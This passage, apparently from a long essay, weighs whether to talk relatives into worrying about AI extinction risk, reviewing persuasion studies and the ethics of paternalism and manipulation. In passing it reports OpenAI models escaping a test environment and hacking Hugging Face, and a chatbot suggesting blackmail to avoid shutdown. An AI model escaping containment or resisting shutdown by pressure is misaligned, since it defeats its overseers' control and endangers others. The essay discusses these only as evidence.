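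The poster answered that ordinary people should have a say in what superintelligence does with their future, that politicians care more about a danger when voters do, and that public opposition would make it easier to talk developers out of building it. The poster also got "bummed out" when nobody knew what they were talking about. These are decent reasons to speak, but the first three are political, the last is about company, and none gives the mother-in-law a way to protect herself. *What we can do to prevent extinction by AI* has the same problem when it responds to a lone person's helplessness with "We are not alone. We are not powerless." That describes what many people might achieve together, but it won't keep her safe if the others don't act.

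A warning might still help her plan her own life, but only if it changes what she ought to do. Mowshowitz thinks catastrophe is very likely if AGI (roughly, AI that can do whatever people can) arrives soon, yet he mostly gives the cautious advice she would hear anyway. He recommends saving for retirement, partly because Americans can empty a retirement account early for a 10% penalty plus tax. He advises against large debts other than a mortgage, since borrowers will still have to repay them if there is no catastrophe. He recalls that nuclear planners at the RAND Corporation paid nothing into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them.

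A rough calculation shows why the advice changes so little. If a listener thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe before she retires, and nothing else about her future changes, each pound she saves is worth about four-fifths of what it was worth to her before. That would seldom make saving a mistake. A 90% chance might well do so, but few listeners will come to believe the chance is that high from one conversation over dinner.

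Careers look more promising because AI already matters to anyone choosing one, but the useful information is usually a timeline. A nephew deciding between accountancy and plumbing would want to know when AI will be able to do accounts. Learning that AI may also kill everyone would hardly help him choose. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, gives different career advice for timelines ranging from a couple of years to a few decades, and much of it concerns moving into work on AI risk.

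Some people could use the notice to move into that kind of work, though a retired mother-in-law, for example, is unlikely to be hired for it. In *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career*, an 80,000 Hours adviser answers a friend who called AI safety "extremely not my skill set" by saying that the field also needs marketers, event planners and people who can get a report published. Rodriguez used to say "Yeah, maybe" when people asked whether they should switch, but now tells listeners to make a plan this week and aim to have applied for several jobs before Christmas. If only a year is left and switching takes three months, she argues, a month's delay wastes more than a tenth of the useful time. But she is speaking to people who already expect superintelligence soon and are scared. She also admits that employers want applicants who understand the field, that some applicants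 will hear nothing back, and that many people drop out once they see how much work switching takes.

Decisions about having children are the hardest case. Mowshowitz advises still having them, even if the world then ends, and would consider changing that advice only for the very few people who are uniquely placed to help. Rodriguez has put off thinking about a second child so that she can work. One couple might wait because they dread what the child would live through, while another might try sooner. Any of these people could be glad of the warning, but an advocate can't know which choice it should lead them to.

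Some people would want to know even if they could do nothing, as some patients want to be told they have an untreatable disease. Mowshowitz suggests asking whether the person you have in mind would. He wouldn't lie to a dying grandmother who asked him if there was a heaven, but he thinks it would be cruel to raise the subject if it wasn't troubling her. He wouldn't hide AI risk from his children either, though he sees no use in telling them that they may not grow up.

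The duty to warn can justify telling someone about the danger and persuading them just enough that they take it seriously. Once the listener understands, the speaker has met that duty and would need new information to justify warning them again. If the listener has no use for the warning and doesn't want to hear it, this argument gives no reason to speak.

### Influence

The argument from influence asks for less from the mother-in-law's own plans, because she matters here as a voter and as someone who talks to other people:

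1. People judge which views are sensible partly by listening to those they trust.
2. Concern can therefore spread through conversation until governments respond to it.
3. Governments that made the danger a priority could reduce it.

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours made the case for speaking up on 25 November 2026. He thinks large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already want more careful development, but the issue isn't yet very important to them. If it were, he thinks politicians would act, because they fear blame for a disaster they were warned about. He advises people who can't change jobs to talk candidly with friends and family, send material to anyone who is starting to worry, give those already worried specific ways to help, and explain their views in group chats where people find them credible. He also wants them to post repeatedly on social media and to write to,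 call and visit their representatives, ending with one specific request. He says they needn't do everything, but should pick one thing and start this week.

Trust is a poor guide on a subject that neither friend has studied. A woman may trust her brother with her house keys and still be wrong to trust him about superintelligence, and families trust sceptics too. Wiblin welcomes a "huge cascading shift" in attitudes as more people speak up. Mowshowitz, despite his own fears, tells readers not to adopt his position or rely mostly on the views of those around them. Wiblin could reply that people will take their cues from somebody, so if worried people keep quiet, they will take them from others. That is true, but someone who thought the danger imaginary could make the same argument. If an advocate gives her reasons as well as expressing alarm, the listener can at least judge those reasons.

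Public attention doesn't reliably produce laws either. Coxon's post reached far more people than any dinner conversation, yet Understanding AI judged a week later that Congress was unlikely to pass any AI legislation before the new year. A week is a very short test, and some company leaders had signalled that they might slow down voluntarily. Transformer argues that the AI safety field may not succeed without much wider public support. Wiblin's most specific evidence is that, in surveys, over 90% of US congressional staff say a visit or a personalised email from a constituent would help to sway an undecided member. These surveys record what staff say about their offices rather than changed votes, and they don't measure how often a worried friend gets someone to write.

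On what governments could do, Wiblin points out that only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence, and that the machines come from a handful of factories and sit in known locations. If China refused to slow down, he thinks the United States could use concessions, threats and, as a last resort, sabotage. An aunt who writes to her congressman to ask for more care has not obviously agreed to that. Some people who share the concern also worry about campaigns to stop AI. A commenter on Soares's post compared the campaigners to Iranian leftists who confidently said the Shah's regime should stop, when much depended on how it stopped. Another replied that many people with this worry would like AI development to stop if it could be done well, but forget to tell outsiders so. An advocate who recruits a relative should tell them that enforcing a slowdown could involve threats or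 sabotage, and that some people who share the concern worry about campaigns to stop AI.

### How far a chain of conversations goes

Wiblin calls opinions "surprisingly contagious", and how far they spread depends heavily on how often people are persuaded. Suppose each convinced person tells eight others and 5% of those come to agree. One person then convinces 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 others on average, who convince 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 more, and so on. The total is 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.67 further converts, so a thousand people would convince about 670 others before the chain died out.

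| Share of listeners who come to agree | Converts per person who speaks | Further converts per starter, in all |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 4 |
| 12% | 0.96 | 24 |
| 15% | 1.2 | Grows until it runs out of new people |

The tipping point is 12.5%, where each speaker recruits exactly one new speaker. These percentages are invented, and it would take experiments to find out whether real conversations come close to them.

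The model also assumes that every convert tells eight people, but many who believe will say nothing. If only half of them speak, the 15% chain stops growing and yields three further converts per starter. The model assumes too that none of the eight has heard the argument before, whereas real friends mostly know one another, so a chain inside one family or office soon reaches people who have. Hearing it from several friends might, however, convince someone whom one friend couldn't. Some listeners will pass on their doubts instead, and some converts will lose interest within months. The model also gives every convert the same weight, although one who takes a job in AI policy may matter more than a thousand who only agree.

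The total leaves out the people who aren't convinced. At 5%, each starter sets off about 13 conversations, and more than 12 of them convince no one. The listeners in those conversations are friends and relatives of the person talking to them, and a few will be annoyed. The calculation would also give the same total for a false rumour.

The argument from influence supports persuasion and, even more, recruitment, since the chain needs people who speak up and politicians respond to people who write to them. Unlike the arguments from candour and warning, it sets no obvious limit on how far to press someone. If raising AI a second time lifts a sister's chance of agreeing from 5% to 6%, the argument favours raising it again, and with everyone's lives at stake it can seem to favour almost anything. One practical limit is that influence depends on trust. A sister who agrees in order to be left alone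 won't tell eight others, and she will be slower to listen next time. But an advocate who only needs her sister's signature on a petition could ignore even this limit, unless she owes her sister something that the calculation leaves out.

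## Whether conversation changes minds

If each person persuaded about AI risk tells eight others, the chain of conversations keeps growing only if more than one in eight listeners is persuaded. Nobody knows whether real conversations persuade that many. No published trial appears to have asked people to talk to a friend or relative about existential risk from AI and then compared the listeners with similar people who had no such conversation. Researchers have instead studied strangers who read headlines, people who attended a lecture, and forecasters who argued for eight weeks. Better experiments exist on other subjects, such as immigration.

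A conversation may lead a listener to believe that AI could kill everyone, to care about this more than about other problems, or to do something about it. Most research on changing minds about AI measures belief, often within the hour. If a father raises his estimate of the risk from 2% to 10% over Sunday lunch and is back at 2% by Thursday, a survey at the end of lunch would count him as persuaded.

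### Headlines and short readings

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran by far the largest experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people online in 2024, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, each with a few opening lines. Others read about the harms AI causes now or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

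Reading a handful of headlines about existential risk led people to rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. An average shift of 0.25 is equivalent to a quarter of the readers moving up one point and the rest not changing their rating. The third study also found a shift of 0.31 on a ten-point scale, but this could well be chance, given how many hypotheses the researchers tested. The effect is small, and we can't tell from these experiments whether it lasts.

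Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as some critics fear. They found no consistent sign that it does. Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. A friend who works on biased hiring software and resents the extinction argument for taking attention away from such problems has a weaker case than she may think.

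A conversation could be more or less persuasive than a headline. A sister can answer her brother's questions and start from what he already believes. But he may find it easier to agree with a headline he reads alone, because he doesn't have to concede anything to a relative.

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson reports much more dramatic results from a pilot study. He gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts on AI risk and asked how it had affected their concern about catastrophe. They spent about three minutes on the whole survey, and 79% said they were more concerned. But he had no control group, and he asked people to judge how their own views had changed, which is harder than stating a view before and after reading. His answer scale also had three options for being more concerned and only one for being less concerned. Wilson cites a Cohen's f of 0.228 as evidence that the texts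 had a moderate impact, but that statistic measures how much the four texts differed from one another in their effects, and those differences could easily be due to chance (p = .179).

Twenty of the 100 were Wilson's friends and family, which makes this the nearest thing to a test on people close to the advocate. But they read a text and filled in a form rather than discussing it with him, and he doesn't report their answers separately. A friend who knows who wrote the survey also has a reason to be kind. In his acknowledgements, Wilson thanks friends and family for letting him talk about AI risk for months, whether they found it interesting or were "just too polite to tell me to stop". The same politeness would make it hard for anyone to measure persuasion within a family, or for an advocate to judge from her mother's face how a conversation went.

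### An evening at Harvard

A lecture with questions is a little more like a conversation. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who urges people to name the danger plainly, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about his book. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers 89 audience members gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

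| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The people who knew least changed their views most. Advocates would hope for this result, but it could also occur if newcomers are easy to sway because they haven't yet thought of the counterarguments. The two experts who went down are too few to support any conclusion.

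Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. People whose estimates shifted also tended to become more confident, which the paper presents as evidence that they had really updated their beliefs. However, an hour with one speaker doesn't seem enough to justify much more confidence about a question that divides experts. A sister who talks her brother into an estimate of 60% might help him by telling him to treat it as tentative.

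Soares and Kestin wrote up their own event, which had no comparison group or later follow-up survey. They acknowledge that people who have just heard a talk may feel some pressure to report a higher number, even anonymously. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have left because they were unimpressed. The audience had also chosen to come, whereas most relatives at dinner haven't chosen to discuss the subject, and few of them start at 50%.

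### What makes the danger believable

Message tests are more helpful for deciding what to say than whether to say it. Messages about extinction came last in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, who suggest that such warnings fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. In a footnote, they suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message.

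That goes well beyond their evidence, since the test only ranked messages against one another. Among people aged 18 to 24, extinction came fourth of the six themes rather than last. Hoes and Gilardi's participants did take in the headlines about extinction, if only slightly. The theory that people fend off reminders of death, called terror management, is also in doubt. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), researchers at 21 laboratories tried to repeat one of its classic experiments and did not find the effect, though defenders of the theory dispute how they analysed the data.

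The third explanation, that the danger resembles nothing people have experienced, fits better with some more recent work. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups that the consultancy held in July and August. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In July, they heard that catastrophe was worth worrying about because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

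In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident. In July, OpenAI models had escaped the sealed environment where the company was testing them and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of this, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people no longer dismissed the future dangers as fearmongering.

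The consultancy gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect. It had also changed other parts of the script, adding an admission that the risk sounds like science fiction and replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber, which had failed because users didn't think they were getting dumber. Any of these changes could have helped. The result is still plausible enough for an advocate to try. A father who is unmoved by a list of worried experts may listen to an account of something a model did. But the incident is evidence that companies can lose control of a model during a test, and the advocate still has to argue that this could lead to everyone dying.

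### Eight weeks of argument

Some advocates believe that the right explanation would persuade nearly anyone. After many conversations with friends and family, Wilson came to think that scepticism comes from not understanding the risks rather than from disagreeing about them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives this some support. He surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least worried were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. (It is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.)

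But the causation may run the other way, because people who find a worry plausible tend to read more about it. Only about one in ten of the experts Field emailed responded. Many of the safety researchers who did came from a single fellowship, so they very likely knew the vocabulary.

The best evidence against this view comes from people who did understand. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 paper *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in spring 2023 that brought together 11 experts worried about AI and 11 sceptics who strongly disagreed with them. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median worried participant spent 31 hours on this and the median sceptic spent 80.

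| Median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap between the worried and sceptical participants' estimates narrowed by about five percentage points, nearly all of it because the worried participants lowered theirs. The sceptics' arguments were not the only cause. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had started giving AI risk after the release of GPT-4. An advocate who enters a long and honest argument should therefore be prepared to be the one who changes their mind.

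Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. They started with different views of the world. The sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried participants thought the arrival of a more intelligent species had often been fatal for less intelligent ones, and that AI might be the next such arrival. If a father can repeat his daughter's case accurately and still thinks she is wrong, they may have different views of history, and explaining the case again won't change his.

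The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more than theory, and the conservatives in Engagious' focus groups reacted in roughly the same way. The two sides looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 points to about 21.5. People who disagree this much will mostly go on disagreeing for years, even if both are reasonable and watch the news.

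The sceptics and the worried group were also closer than their headline forecasts implied. The project defined "existential catastrophe" as extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, which excludes a future in which billions of people live comfortably under the control of machines. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. One sceptic remarked that a 1% risk is a high risk. A couple who have argued for months about whether AI will kill everyone by 2040 might find that they agree about a good deal if they discussed a wider range of disasters over a longer period.

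The organisers picked these people because they disagreed, so a small shift is not surprising. Most relatives have no settled estimate to defend and might move further, as the newcomers at Harvard did. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had joined similar projects in other fields whether they or their opponent had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave an answer too complicated to count as either, for example that both sides had perhaps moved a little towards the middle.

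### Climate talk at home and politics on the doorstep

The evidence on families comes from research on climate change. For *Discussing global warming leads to greater acceptance of climate science*, Goldberg and colleagues (2019) surveyed the same Americans twice. People who discussed the subject more with friends and family later had a more accurate idea of how much scientists agree about it, which was associated with more belief in climate change and more worry about it. Those who knew about the agreement also went on to discuss the subject more, so discussion and belief seemed to reinforce each other. However, the study did not assign conversations at random, and people who are becoming worried may seek them out.

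Even if conversation did cause the change, it might not work the same way for AI. Someone talking about climate change can pass on the simple, striking fact that nearly all climate scientists agree. An advocate who describes expert opinion on AI accurately has to say that experts disagree widely and that the median estimate in the best-known survey was 5%. Some listeners will find 5% alarming, but it won't settle the matter for them.

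*Children can foster climate change concern among their parents* (Lawson et al., 2019) reports an experiment in North Carolina in which some middle-school pupils took a course on climate change. Their parents ended up more concerned about it than parents in a control group. The effect was strongest among fathers and conservatives, who had been the least concerned at the start, and daughters seemed to be especially persuasive. So people can persuade their own parents, including sceptical ones. But these were children passing on what a teacher had taught them, and few parents suspect a child of trying to recruit them to a cause. They may be warier of an adult daughter who works in AI policy.

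The strongest evidence on conversation itself comes from canvassers who knock on strangers' doors. In 2014 *Science* published a study in which a short talk with a gay canvasser seemed to win lasting support for same-sex marriage. The journal retracted it in 2015 after David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found irregularities in the data that suggested fraud. In 2016 Broockman and Kalla reported an experiment in Miami in which a conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

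*Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) reports three field experiments with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. In the first, on unauthorised immigrants, canvassers who only gave arguments had no effect. When they also listened without judging, and they and the voters exchanged personal stories, voters' attitudes softened for at least four months. The effect was small but durable by the standards of this research, at 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 53rd percentile. By contrast, Kalla and Broockman's 2018 analysis of 49 field experiments put the average effect of ordinary campaign contact on how people vote in general elections at about zero.

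An advocate could copy the method by asking her uncle what he thinks about AI, listening properly, and telling him how she came to worry. This would probably be more pleasant than a lecture, but it is less clear whether it would change his mind about AI. He can learn something about immigrants from a story about an immigrant neighbour, but her story about lying awake over superintelligence would be mostly about her. If he came to share her estimate of the risk out of sympathy, he would have learned little about AI.

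Experiments with chatbots give more reason to think that argument can change minds. In earlier work, an AI answered each person's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory with evidence against them, and belief fell substantially and durably. A follow-up paper, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that such dialogues also worked when people thought the AI was human, so the facts seem to matter more than who delivers them. Few people can recall such facts in conversation, though. The chatbots were also correcting unfounded beliefs, whereas nobody can yet check whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

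People may still find it easier to concede to a machine. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports that debate participants who thought their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards its position than those who thought it was human. This is only a correlation, with an uncertainty range of 3% to 83%. One plausible explanation is that conceding a point to a person hurts people's pride, perhaps more so when that person is a younger brother.

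### The parents who read thirteen pages

Advocates often rely on stories instead. In one, a forum commenter's stubborn 65-year-old parents had dismissed AI risk out of hand for more than five years. The commenter got them to read the 13-page chapter on AI in *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord. Afterwards, both parents were convinced that advanced AI was a serious problem.

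The story is good evidence that older, sceptical parents can change their minds, but almost no evidence of how often they do. If 1,000 people gave their parents the chapter and it worked in 3% of families, there would be 30 happy stories, and the other 970 people would have little reason to post anything. The parents had also presumably heard a good deal about AI from their child and the news over the previous five years, which may have made them more receptive to the chapter. We don't know what they thought a year later, or whether they did anything as a result.

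Parents may be more open to the argument if they read it in a book than if they hear it from their child, because alone they can stop, go back, and change their minds without anyone watching. This is a guess, but trying it takes little effort if the parent is willing.

In other stories, people hear about AI risk and are not persuaded. One newcomer to effective altruism looked for material on it, found a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, and decided that the idea was stupid and not worth thinking about. The YouTube star Hank Green made a paid post about AI risk with the campaign group ControlAI and interviewed a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yet in a statement quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, he said that he takes the different views seriously but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

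Large audiences are not good evidence of persuasion either. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, spoke at the same gathering of video makers as Ladish and described one of his videos that had flopped. It covered an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. He changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail in the research paper, and the video then got 10 million views. The new title made people click, but the view count doesn't show what they believed afterwards.

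### Priority and action

At Harvard, the share of the audience who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. This is the best result on priority in any of the AI studies, but people could agree without giving up another priority. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* looked at members of the American public who rejected the same statement, about a quarter of those polled. Their most common reason, at 36%, was that other problems mattered more, and many named climate change. More evidence that AI is dangerous would not address this objection, because the people who raise it may already think AI is dangerous.

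People can also support a policy without believing that AI is an existential risk. Participants in Engagious' July groups backed all six measures they heard about, including mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives preferred the specific rules to "more regulation" in general. So an advocate who wants her uncle to support testing of AI systems may not need to argue with him about whether AI could kill everyone. But his support for incident reporting won't help much if she wants him to understand why she can't sleep.

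Caring about an issue doesn't reliably lead to action either. In focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the threat to their own job with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. Hoes and Gilardi recorded whether participants signed a petition, but their article gives results only for participants' beliefs. None of the AI studies followed listeners long enough to see whether they wrote to a politician, gave money or changed jobs.

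Researchers could answer much of this with a trial at moderate cost. They could recruit several hundred advocates and ask each to name two relatives who live apart and with whom they have never discussed AI. A coin toss would decide which relative the advocate talks to. A month later, someone with no tie to the advocate would ask both relatives what they believe, how much the issue matters to them compared with others, and whether they have done anything about it. If 5% of the listeners had come to agree with the advocate, against 1% of the other relatives, about 280 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. The researchers could also ask the listeners whether they were glad to have had the conversation.

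## When persuading a friend wrongs them

Several philosophers think that rational persuasion can wrong the listener, though most people regard it as the respectful alternative to tricks and threats. In rational persuasion, the speaker gives reasons and evidence and hopes that the listener will change her mind because she sees their force. She can end up agreeing and still wish that the conversation had never happened, perhaps because her friend talked down to her, or because she found out later that he had suggested a walk only so that he could convince her.

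### Distrust and intrusion

In *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014), George Tsai argues that someone can offer a friend nothing but good reasons and still treat her paternalistically, as a person who can't look after her own interests. In his main example, Claire has places at several law schools and on a few philosophy PhD programmes, and her father, Peter, doubts that she will think the choice through properly. Although she has a month to decide, he gives her income statistics, placement data and testimonials straight away, and makes it plain that he wants her to choose law. He isn't open to hearing that he is wrong.

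As Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, sets out the argument, persuasion is paternalistic if it meets three conditions:

1. The persuader acts out of distrust in the listener's ability to gather and weigh evidence about her own good.
2. The persuader conveys this distrust to her, directly or indirectly.
3. The persuader intrudes on her thinking, so that she loses the chance to work through the reasons independently.

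An advocate could meet all three with a reading list. Suppose a sister thinks her brother is too lazy to look into AI risk, tells him she has done the reading for him, and answers each objection before he has time to think of it. He may end up with a true belief, but he did little of the thinking behind it. If she had sent one article and waited for his questions, she would have left most of that thinking to him.

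Paternalism aims at the listener's own good, but advocates often have other aims. A sister who wants to warn her brother about a danger to his life fits Tsai's description. If she only wants his vote, she isn't acting for his sake, so she isn't being paternalistic. He may not find this any better, since Claire could at least say that her father was thinking of her.

Galley replies that all three conditions come in degrees. Anyone who tries to persuade a listener must think the listener has missed something, and everyone relies on others for facts they haven't had time to find. Few people would object if Peter had thought only that Claire might have missed one useful article, and had told her that the decision was hers. Galley objects to how far Peter went, his air of authority, and above all his refusal to listen to Claire's reasons in return.

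Galley also thinks silence can be paternalistic. He imagines David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation. David meets a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child, but he says nothing because he considers her incapable of following the evidence. An advocate may be insulting her father in the same way if she has explained superintelligence to all her friends but never to him, because she thinks he wouldn't understand. Her silence would be harmless if she had another reason for it, such as that she didn't understand the subject well herself or that he was busy at work.

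Other critics accept that Tsai has found a real wrong but disagree about what it is. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, it is because the speaker interferes with someone's inquiry to improve their beliefs. That fits AI risk rather well, since the advocate mostly wants to change her brother's beliefs. Harter (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, thinks objectionable persuasion is wrong because it goes against the listener's will.

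Harter's version is the easiest to use. The sister can ask her brother whether he wants to hear about it, instead of working out how much distrust she is showing. If he asks for the full reading list, she does not wrong him by sending it, but if he has said "not now", he can fairly complain about even one article. But people often don't know whether they want to hear something until they have heard it. For example, few people resent an unrequested warning about a gas leak if the leak is real.

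### Urging a friend to change career

In *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy* (2022), Farbod Akhlaghi writes about a narrower group of choices, those that change who a person is. Akhlaghi calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you can learn only by having it and also changes your core values and desires. Becoming a parent is a standard example, and starting a career can be another. In one of his cases, Siavash is thinking of leaving a well-paid city job to become a school teacher, and his best friend Shireen considers trying to stop him.

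In Akhlaghi's view, Shireen can't justify stepping in on the grounds that teaching would be bad for Siavash, that staying put is in his best interests, or that he could expect to be happier where he is. Neither she nor Siavash can know what teaching would be like for him until he has tried it. The job may also change what he wants, and it seems arbitrary to favour his present wishes over his future ones. But there can't be a complete ban on interfering, since friends may clearly stop someone who wants to find out what a killing spree is like.

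Akhlaghi therefore proposes a right to "revelatory autonomy", which is the right to decide for yourself whether to discover who you will become. Others may interfere only if something outweighs it, and they need much stronger reasons to interfere with a choice about university than with somebody's first cheeseburger. He counts rational persuasion as interference. Shireen could respect Siavash as a reasoner and still violate the right, by arguing too early or too forcefully, or by speaking as if she knew what teaching would be like for him. (If he asks her for facts, she may be free to give them. Christ's College, Cambridge, reports that Akhlaghi accepts some advice of this kind.)

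Advocates usually urge a change rather than try to prevent one. A contented geography teacher isn't facing a transformative choice until a friend tells him to retrain for AI policy. Akhlaghi's right would protect him more directly if he were about to have a second child and his friend argued that AI work should come first. *Don't Tell Me to Change* (Silver, 2026) applies better to the contented teacher. It argues that people also have a right not to undergo transformative experiences and to affirm who they already are, and that many supposed moral duties would require them to give this up. On that view, a friend who tells the teacher he has a duty to switch is asking him to give up this right as well as his evenings and part of his salary. Still, a right to stay as he is doesn't obviously forbid anyone to suggest a change, because he can say no.

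An advocate might answer that extinction outweighs a friend's right to decide in peace. Suppose one more person in the field lowered the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million. With about eight billion people alive, that would save 80 lives on average. The probability is invented, and a recruit might do no good at all, but almost any guess looks large when multiplied by eight billion. If this argument were enough, the advocate could override the right whenever she liked, and so could anyone who feared a different catastrophe. She also doesn't need to override it, because she can tell the teacher how she sees the risk and what the work involves, and admit that she has no idea whether he would enjoy it.

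*Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* (*Res Publica*, 2025) attacks the whole theory, arguing among other things that it handles uncertainty no better than the views it was meant to replace. Shireen's case shows why one might think so. To judge whether anything outweighs Siavash's right, she needs some idea of how badly teaching could go for him, which she supposedly can't know. Akhlaghi may also underrate what friends can tell each other. Someone who has moved from teaching to AI policy can't say how the move would feel for the geography teacher, but she can say how long she was out of work. These objections don't undermine his more modest point that nobody should tell a friend "You'd love it" about a life the friend has never lived.

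### Fear, flattery and a hidden aim

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or subverts the listener's own judgement. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle thought that it makes up a large share of the wrongs people do to friends and loved ones, even when they would never steal from them. His article for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists tactics that include nagging, making someone feel guilty, charming them into wanting to please you, exaggerating the advantages of what you want them to do, and inducing an emotion that makes doing it seem more appropriate than it is.

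On Noggle's own theory, a manipulator tries to give someone beliefs, desires or feelings that fall short of what the manipulator considers ideal. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, regards this as the most significant of the recent attempts to define manipulation. On this theory, an advocate who is terrified because she thinks catastrophe is likely, and who lets her friend see it, isn't manipulating him, even if she is wrong about AI. But she is manipulating him if she puts the chance at 2% and describes the death of his children because that will get him to sign a petition. The theory doesn't count sincere fanatics as manipulators, but a man whose panic keeps his friend awake for a month has still given that friend grounds for complaint.

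Flattery is harder to judge because it can be sincere. Someone who says "You're the cleverest person I know, so you'll see this at once" may mean it kindly, but the listener now can't disagree without giving up the compliment. Telling an accountant that AI safety organisations need accountants is different, if it's true, because he can use the information.

An advocate can also mislead someone with true statements, for example by telling her uncle that leading AI models have attempted blackmail and leaving out that it happened in a simulation. Mitchell and Douglas (2024) argue in *Wrongful rational persuasion online* that persuasion by reasons can share the features that make manipulation wrong, and that this is especially likely online. Someone who chooses which links a friend sees each week has many chances to mislead them this way. Joshi, in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*,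 adds that it is risky to steer someone's evidence even for their own good, because pieces of evidence interact in complicated ways. The uncle, for example, might also come to distrust the software that reads his hospital scans. Nobody can mention everything, so the advocate should ask herself whether she left out the simulation to save time or because it weakened her case.

*The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* argues that manipulation always involves deception about what the manipulator intends. On this view, a guilt trip that both people recognise is not manipulation, though it may still be pressure. But someone who invites you to "catch up" when she plans to recruit you is manipulating you, even if everything she then says is true. She could avoid this by saying, "I'd like to try to talk you into something, is that all right?"

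Even open persuasion may wrong a friend when the belief in question is part of their identity. Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, observes that people keep many political beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as belonging to a group, while taking pride in having reached them by reasoning. A cousin who works at an AI company may believe that its models are safe partly because his friendships and self-respect depend on it. If the advocate ignores these motives and talks only about alignment, Marshall would call her insensitive. If she says, "You only think that because of your job," she is uncivil. If she tries to influence the motives without telling him, perhaps by praising colleagues of his who resigned, she is manipulating him.

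Marshall generally favours persuasion and thinks it can be justified despite all this. The argument also rests on psychological claims about how much such personal reasons matter, and it barely applies to an aunt who has never had a view about AI. But it applies to advocates as much as to anyone. Some of them have built their friendships and careers around the danger, so a sceptical brother who wants to change the mind of a sister like that faces the same awkward choice.

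### What friendship adds

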